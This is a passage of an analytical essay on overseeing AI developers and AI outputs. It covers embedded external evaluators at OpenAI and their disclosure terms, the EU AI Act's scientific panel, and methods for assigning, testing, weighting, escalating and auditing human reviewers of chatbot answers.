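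Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI reviews and approves the staff whom Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

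Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the rules on what Apollo can publish. This is how they compare with the other published terms:

| Evaluator | What the company can keep out of a public report | What the evaluator can still disclose |
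|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Certain sensitive information | Its conclusions, which Anthropic can't veto |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affected its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how redactions affected its conclusions |

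If Transluce found serious deception in an unreleased model and none in a released one, the public would read only about the released model because of the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. The board's committee would know about both, but it belongs to the organisation under review.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. That gives readers a reason to be suspicious, though they won't know what the employee said.

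Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may deter employees who want to report a problem quietly. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

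The hope of better access next year could compromise an evaluator's independence even without payment, because it gives the evaluator a reason to be tactful this year. Transluce says that it and OpenAI intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not yet agreed the details. So far the evaluators have been fairly blunt. Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like", and Apollo has said its own terms fall short of a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

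Goodfire's position is the most awkward. The main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve their models, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the possibility of another offer gives it an unusually strong reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI's protocols for the programme include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". These rules can slow the movement of staff between evaluator and developer, but they do less about a possible sale of the whole firm.

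### The EU's scientific panel

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission, not the companies under review, selects a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office and can alert it to serious risks from general-purpose AI models. Members must have current scientific or technical expertise and be independent of any AI provider. They must declare their interests publicly and may not seek or take instructions from anyone in their work for the panel.

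These rules limit the influence of pay and the hope of further work more directly than the arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, because a company can't end a panel member's appointment after an unfavourable opinion. They do less about shared outlook, which rarely appears in a declaration of interests. Much also depends on how strictly the Commission interprets independence. Many people who understand the most advanced models have worked for the companies that build them or received research funding from them. If the Commission excluded them all, it could lose the knowledge it needs to recognise a danger. The NIH might have a similar problem if it removed every reviewer who knew an applicant's field.

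## How an assignment system can combine experts, generalists and chance

A developer can use specialists, generalists and random selection for different purposes within one system. Suppose it has 10,000 chatbot answers about medicines to check and 1,000 reviewers, 20 of them pharmacists. It could test the reviewers, score how well each one suits each answer and exclude anyone with a conflict of interest. It could then draw reviewers by lottery, combine their verdicts, send doubtful answers to a pharmacist and audit a random sample of the rest.

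### Testing reviewers on answers with known faults

To test its reviewers, the developer needs reference answers it can trust. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which senior experts write standards and a larger pool of experts, most of whom didn't help write them, applies them to a varied set of AI responses. A senior expert settles individual disputes, and the pattern of disputes shows where the instructions need work. When reasonable experts disagree more deeply, a larger group decides. The procedure produces labels for testing LLM judges, but a developer could also use them to test human reviewers.

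The experts also need practice before their labels count. The developer could match them to items by sub-specialty and start them all on the same batch, with plenty of borderline cases. It should have the experts reconcile disputed items before the labels become final. It should also name a tie-breaker in advance, so that nobody can choose one to favor a side.

*RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how AI models apply content moderation rules, had annotators label pilot cases alone and then discuss their disagreements with an adjudicator. It left those cases out of its reported agreement figures, because people who have just discussed a case will naturally agree about it. Practising together also carries a risk, because experts can adopt one another's mistakes along with the standard.

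A reviewer's test score is only an estimate of their accuracy. Someone who judges 18 of 20 answers correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy from 68% to 99%. For someone who gets 90 out of 100 right, the range is 82% to 95%. Twenty items are enough to spot a person who is guessing, but not to rank good reviewers. The test needs sound answers as well as faulty ones, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

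Testing can change which reviewers are cheapest. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people decided whether "they" in a sentence meant one person or several. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 items, but the researchers also paid workers whose responses they discarded, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable items. Local students cost $68.75. The students were also more accurate (80.8%) than crowd workers who had described themselves as experts in English, so a developer shouldn't rely on self-described expertise.

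### Scoring the match and removing conflicts

Academic conferences have to match thousands of papers to reviewers, and they have developed methods that AI developers could borrow. According to Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, organisers typically combine up to three signals: how closely a paper's text resembles the reviewer's own papers, whether the two share a subject area, and the reviewer's "bid", which states how much they want to review the paper. A simple version is

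match score = w × text similarity + (1 − w) × bid,

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Organisers usually choose the formula by judgement and check a few of the matches it produces. An AI developer could replace text similarity with a reviewer's test results on similar answers.

Bids show what people like to review, but dishonest reviewers can exploit them. In *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) simulated a reviewer who bid for one target paper and against all the others. Under the usual method, which maximises total match quality, the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding but was certain to get it by bidding this way. Even the hundredth-best match had more than a one-in-four chance of getting it with such bids. A pharmacist who wanted to protect a particular chatbot could do the same by claiming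 special knowledge of the drugs it discusses.

The developer can rule out a known conflict by setting the chance of that pairing to zero. Doubtful cases are harder because excluding everyone with a connection to the work can remove useful knowledge, as Li found. With a lottery, the developer can compromise by keeping a pharmacist who once worked for it in the pool, but with only a small chance of getting any answer from its chatbot.

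### Drawing reviewers with a cap

Jecmen and colleagues' method has two stages. The first calculates F(r, p), the chance that reviewer r will get item p. If S(r, p) is their match score, the method chooses the chances that maximise

the sum of S(r, p) × F(r, p) over all reviewers and items,

subject to three conditions:

- The chances for each item add up to the number of reviews it needs.
- The chances for each reviewer add up to no more than that person's workload limit.
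- No chance exceeds the cap for that reviewer and item.

This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve quickly. Suppose that one answer needs one review, and three pharmacists with match scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have time to do it:

| Rule | Chance for each pharmacist | Expected match score |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100%, 0%, 0% | 0.90 |
| Cap of one half | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0.85 |
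| Cap of 40% | 40%, 40%, 20% | 0.78 |
| Pure lottery | 33% each | 0.73 |

If each reviewer's chance of being assigned an answer is capped at one half, no reviewer can be sure of getting it, but it still goes to one of the two best matches. The expected score falls by only 0.05. Tighter caps lower it further because they bring in weaker matches.

The second stage turns the chances into an assignment that respects the workload limits. Drawing separately for each item could break those limits. If pharmacists A and B each have a 50% chance of getting each of two answers, separate draws would give both answers to the same person half the time. The method instead finds a loop of undecided pairings, such as A with answer 1, answer 1 with B, B with answer 2, and answer 2 with A. It alternately raises and lowers the chances around the loop until at least one reaches 0% or 100%. In this example, either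 A gets answer 1 and B gets answer 2, or the reverse. A random draw picks the direction, with odds that leave every pairing's overall chance unchanged. The method repeats this until it has settled every pairing.

Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, with 911 papers and 2,435 reviewers. When they capped each reviewer's chance of getting any given paper at one half, the total match score was 90.8% of the highest possible, and the calculation took about 41 seconds. The dishonest bidder's chance of getting the target paper never rose above one half.

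The method can also keep close associates off the same item. Jecmen and colleagues tested this by dividing reviewers into random groups of 15, each representing one institution, and never letting two members of a group review the same paper. The total score didn't fall any further, and with only three very large groups it fell by less than 1%. In AI oversight, the same rule could stop two pharmacists who trained together from checking the same answer, which would make the errors of that answer's reviewers less correlated. Arbitrary rules about who may not work together make the best assignment very hard to compute, but it is still easy to compute if each reviewer belongs to only one group.

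OpenReview, a platform that many conferences use, has offered the capped lottery since 2021. *A Unified Framework for Scalable and Robust Paper Assignment* (2026) describes later methods that spread the chances more widely among strong reviewers or keep panels diverse. It also proposes one that can handle the largest conferences, which now receive more than 10,000 papers.

### How much protection a lottery gives

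A cap of one half limits what one dishonest reviewer can do, but not what several can do together. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) works out the risk for an author with m allies in the pool. If the organisers draw R reviewers purely at random from N candidates, the chance of picking at least one ally is

1 − C(N − m, R) / C(N, R),

which is never more than R × m / N. With four allies among 1,000 candidates and three reviewers per paper, the chance is about 1.2%. With 100 candidates it is about 12%.

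A large pool offers much less protection if allies can ask for the paper. If each of m allies asks and each request succeeds independently with probability π, the chance that at least one succeeds is at least 1 − (1 − π)^m, however large the pool. With four allies and a π of one half, this lower bound is about 94%. To keep the risk at 10% with four allies, π could be no more than about 2.6%. A developer worried about groups rather than individuals therefore needs a much lower cap on the probability that a request succeeds, or should ignore reviewers' requests.

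The formula also shows why a lottery among specialists is weaker than a lottery among generalists. Suppose four of the 20 pharmacists have friends on the chatbot's team, and the developer doesn't know. If three pharmacists drawn at random review each answer, the panel will include at least one of the four 51% of the time. It will include two or more, enough to decide a majority vote, about 9% of the time. The developer has to recruit more pharmacists to get the full benefit of the draw.

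### Estimating what another rule would have done

Lotteries also help a developer to improve its assignment rule. Normally it sees only the reviews that its current rule produced. If a manager picks the reviewers, hospital pharmacists may seem better than community pharmacists only because they got easier questions. If a lottery with known chances picks them, the developer can *reweight* the results to estimate what a different rule would have achieved. Each review gets the weight

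chance of this pairing under the new rule / chance under the old rule.

For example, a lottery sends each question to a hospital pharmacist or a community pharmacist with equal probability. In 100 reviews, split evenly, the hospital pharmacists find 80% of the planted faults and the community pharmacists find 60%. The developer can use these reviews to estimate the detection rate if 80% of the questions went to hospital pharmacists, without running a new experiment. It weights each hospital pharmacist's review by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each community pharmacist's review by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The estimated detection rate is (50 × 80% × 1.6 + 50 × 60% × 0.4) / 100, or 76%, compared with 70% under the current rule.

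Saveski and colleagues used this approach on two events that had adopted the capped lottery. One was a 2021 workshop on data privacy, with 95 papers and 35 reviewers. The other was AAAI 2022, a large AI conference, with 8,450 papers and 3,145 senior reviewers. They measured quality by how much expertise reviewers said they had on their assigned papers. The workshop had given text similarity and bids equal weight, and they estimated that giving text similarity a weight between 0.75 and 0.9 would have raised reported expertise significantly. At AAAI, giving text similarity little weight would have made matches worse.

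They also estimated that removing the lottery would have made little difference to reported expertise at the workshop and raised it only slightly at AAAI. Match scores are a rough guide to expertise, and a reviewer with a score of 0.8 may do just as well as one with 0.9, so the loss in match scores that Jecmen and colleagues calculated may overstate the harm.

Reweighting can't estimate results for pairings that the old rule could never make, because calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. If the lottery never sent a drug question to a nurse, the developer has no results to reweight and can only predict them or calculate the best and worst possible cases. Saveski and colleagues narrowed that range by assuming, among other things, that a reviewer who scores at least as high as another on every signal reports at least as much expertise. Where they could check this assumption, it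 held 76% to 80% of the time. Self-reported expertise is also a weak measure of quality, since a confident reviewer may still miss errors. An AI developer could measure quality better by counting the planted faults that reviewers catch, as in the example.

### Combining verdicts without an answer key

When several people review an answer, the developer has to combine their verdicts into one. A majority vote gives every reviewer equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to give better reviewers more weight even when nobody knows which verdicts are correct. Their model assumes that each item has one true category, that each reviewer has fixed error rates for each category, and that reviewers err independently.

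Under those assumptions, agreement reveals accuracy. Take reviewers who are equally accurate on safe and unsafe answers. If a reviewer is right with probability p, let a = 2p − 1, so that a is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who never errs. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p_1 × p_2 + (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) = (1 + a_1 × a_2) / 2.

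Suppose Alice agrees with each of Ben and Carla on 58% of answers, while Ben and Carla agree on 52%. The products of their values of a are then 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. Multiplying the two products that involve Alice and dividing by the third gives her a² = 0.64, so a is 0.8 and she is right 90% of the time. Ben and Carla are each right 60% of the time. The same agreement rates would occur if Alice were right 10% of the time and the others 40%, so the developer has to assume that most reviewers do better than guessing.

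If Alice calls an answer unsafe while Ben and Carla call it safe, a majority vote passes it. When safe and unsafe answers are equally common, the odds that it is unsafe are

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1,

so the weighted verdict is that the answer is unsafe, with a probability of 80%.

The full method handles many reviewers and categories. It starts with the majority verdicts as provisional answers, uses them to estimate each reviewer's error rates, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each answer. It repeats the last two steps until the results stop changing.

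The method fails badly when most reviewers share an error. Suppose three generalists and a pharmacist each review 100 answers. All four correctly approve 60 sound answers and reject 20 obviously dangerous ones. The other 20 are fluently written but recommend overdoses, and only the pharmacist rejects them. The generalists are right 80% of the time, but the method treats the majority verdict as correct, so it gives them a perfect record and counts the pharmacist's 20 correct rejections as false alarms. Repeating the steps doesn't help, because the method now gives the pharmacist's objections no weight against three reviewers with apparently perfect records.

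Adding generalists would make the result look even more certain. The developer needs some answers whose faults it already knows, like the expert labels that Snow and colleagues used to weight crowd workers. If those include fluent answers that recommend an overdose, the developer can see that generalists miss such errors. The model also doesn't suit questions of value, where it would treat members of a minority as unreliable because they see a threat that others don't.

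When one of the reviewers is an LLM judge, the developer can use experts to correct it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) criticises the common practice of checking the judge against experts on a convenient set of items and then relying on the judge alone. Agreement can vary widely within one task. In research the paper cites, chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication. The paper proposes having experts rate a carefully chosen subset and combining their ratings with the judge's. In the simplest version, if the judge gives 10,000 answers an average score of 82, and experts score a random 200 of them five points lower on average than the judge did, the corrected average is 77. This corrects the average but doesn't show which of the other 9,800 answers the judge overrated.

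### When an expert is worth the fee

To decide whether to send an answer on to an expert, the developer can compare the expected costs. Let e_1 be the chance that the verdict is wrong after the first check, e_2 the chance that it is wrong after an expert review, L the cost of an error and c the extra fee. Stopping after the first check costs e_1 × L on average, while going on to the expert costs e_2 × L + c. The expert is therefore worth paying for when

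(e_1 − e_2) × L > c.

Suppose that an error costs $1,000 and that a pharmacist's review would reduce the chance of an error from 8% to 2%. The benefit is (8% − 2%) × $1,000 = $60, so the review is worth a $50 fee. If an error cost only $500, the benefit would be $30, and the developer should stop after the first check. The same rule applies to a slow expert if c includes the cost of waiting.

The calculation has to use the error rate for the specific answer. An average of 8% could mean that 90% of answers have a 3% chance of error and the other 10% have a 53% chance. Sending every answer to the pharmacist would save an average of $60 − $50 = $10 per answer. If the developer could identify the risky tenth and send only those, each would save (53% − 2%) × $1,000 − $50 = $460, or $46 averaged over all answers, so most of the value of escalation here comes from knowing which answers are risky.

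In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to content moderation. A language model decides whether a post breaks a platform's rules, and a second, simpler model estimates how likely that decision is to be right. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the post goes to a person. Bachar and colleagues set the cost of a human review at about 64% of the cost of an error. If people never err, a review should be worth its cost only when the chance of an error exceeds 64%. But their formula adds a cost for each error the system misses and also subtracts one for each error it catches, which counts the benefit of catching an error twice. That lowers the break-even point to 32%, so a developer who copied the formula would send too many posts to people.

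A more useful idea in the same work is to have the language model label the reason for its uncertainty as either missing evidence, such as an unclear video frame, or a case the rules don't cover. Posts with missing evidence go to a senior reviewer, while cases the rules don't cover go to whoever writes the rules, because a pharmacist can't settle a dispute about whether an answer needs a disclaimer if the developer has never decided.

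### Routers in practice

Several recent systems learn which items need a person. For *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 preference comparisons, with labels from both people and a language model, to train a router that predicts which mix of these labels will produce the best reward model. Its mixes beat labels from people alone or the language model alone by 7% to 13% on RewardBench, a test of reward models. Prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns benefited most from human labels. RewardBench scores don't measure whether the router sent the most dangerous mistakes to people.

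Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Reasoning Router*, tested a router at the online furniture seller Wayfair. The task was to decide whether a photo could serve as a product's main image, which meant checking 11 rules, such as whether it showed a person or any added text. The system could use Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with or without extra reasoning, or send the photo to a person if both seemed likely to fail. These are the results for 1,405 photos:

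| Method | Correct decisions | Photos sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| Model without extra reasoning | 68.0% | None |
| Model with extra reasoning | 69.3% | None |
| Router based on the models' stated confidence | 82.0% | 20.0% |
| Lyu and colleagues' router | 82.8% | 21.7% |

The study counted every photo sent to a person as correct, so even random escalation would have raised the score. Without human review, the same router was right 69.5% of the time. Sending a random 21.7% of photos to people would have raised that to about 76%, roughly half of the total gain, and the other half came from choosing which photos to send. The router was barely more accurate than the simpler one based on confidence, but it used less reasoning. The router was still wrong on about 22% of the photos it didn't send to people.

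Stated confidence worked fairly well on Wayfair's photos, but it isn't always reliable. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) asked an LLM judge to predict the rolls of 500 loaded three-sided dice from written descriptions. When a description contained no information, the judge's average confidence was 91 out of 100. When the only information was that the die was weighted, confidence fell to 0.4, although the predictions were about as inaccurate in both cases.

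Lail also separates two reasons a judge may be unsure about an item. The judge may lack information about what experts would say, in which case asking some of them helps. Or the experts may be divided, in which case more labels will only confirm the split. He tested this on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labeled by 100 people for whether one sentence followed from the other. The judge had to predict how the labels would divide. When the budget covered labels for a tenth of the pairs, choosing those where the judge seemed to lack the most information reduced prediction error by 15.0 units, compared with 8.2 for choosing those with the most uncertainty from both sources combined. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels reduced it by 14.3, so a developer may not need a more elaborate method.

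Experts can also spend their time improving the instructions instead of judging item after item. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), six language models used an early set of instructions to label the strategies in 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions. The researchers scored disagreement from 0, when all six models chose the same label, to 1, when each chose a different one. Experts then labelled some of the most disputed remarks and explained their reasoning, and a language model rewrote the instructions to reflect those labels and explanations.

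Language models that followed the rewritten instructions agreed with expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for instructions that two experts had revised by hand over six months. The new method took only a few additional hours of expert time, but the experts who gave the feedback already knew the task well, and those hours exclude the time they had spent learning it. When experts answered general questions about the disputed cases without seeing them, the best result was 60.5%. Even with the best instructions, more than a third of the models' labels differed from the experts' labels, so the method speeds up writing rules more than it removes the need for review.

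### Errors that raise no flag

All these routers depend on some visible sign of trouble, and in medicine those signs can be weak. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict physicians' disagreements on HealthBench. Surface features such as an answer's length gave an AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy) of only 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. Predictors that used a numerical summary of the whole case's meaning did no better than guessing, at 0.485. The researchers cite earlier work that reached 0.78 for expert disagreement about photographs of the eye, so flags may work better when the difficulty is visible in the item itself.

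Even a perfect predictor of disagreement would miss errors that everyone shares. If six language models have all learned the same wrong dose, they will all give that dose with high confidence, and the answer will not go to the pharmacist. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 chatbot answers are wrong, and the models disagree about 1,000 answers, including 500 of the wrong ones. A pharmacist who reviewed all 1,000 could correct those 500. The other 300 would be among the 9,000 answers that nobody flagged, and the developer would have no record of a problem with them.

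### Auditing a random sample

To estimate how many errors the flags missed, the developer has to check a random sample of unflagged answers. If 1% of the unflagged answers are wrong, the chance that a sample of 300 contains no errors is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if a pharmacist checks 300 and finds no errors, the developer can be 95% confident that the error rate among unflagged answers is below about 1%. When the sample contains no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked. If the pharmacist finds one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

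In the example, 300 of the 9,000 unflagged answers are wrong, or 3.3%. A random sample of 300 would contain about ten of them and would almost always contain at least one. At $50 a review, the audit would cost $15,000. Even a 1% error rate would leave 90 wrong answers among the 9,000. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews without an error and cost $150,000, which is worth paying only if a missed error could do serious harm.

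The calculation assumes that the pharmacist auditing the sample notices every error. If the pharmacist notices only half of them, finding none in 300 answers shows only that the error rate is below about 2%. If the pharmacist shares the blind spot that let the errors through, a clean result shows nothing about those errors. The developer can estimate what share of errors the pharmacist notices by mixing in answers with planted faults. The developer should also hide the first verdict from the auditor and choose the auditor by lottery, as in Gujarat, where the threat of random repeat checks was part of the system that made pollution auditors more honest.

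Choosing the sample more carefully can save money, but it gives up this guarantee. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely an LLM judge agrees with people from a small number of human labels. It draws 20 random subsets of the items and measures the judge's agreement with other language models on each. People then label the subset where that agreement is closest to its value for the whole collection. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with a single random subset, and needed about a third fewer human labels.

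The method works well when the other models predict well how people would differ from the judge. If all the models accept the same wrong dose, their agreement gives no reason to prefer a subset that contains that error. The estimate can also be biased, unlike the average from a simple random sample. A developer could use the cheaper method to compare LLM judges during development and keep the random audit for answers that nobody flagged.

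When the audit finds an error, the developer should search for similar ones among the other unflagged answers before correcting the flags. If the pharmacist finds one tenfold overdose of lisinopril, searching for every answer that mentions the drug may turn up several more with little effort. The developer should then check the corrected system on a new random sample, because the old one guided the corrections.
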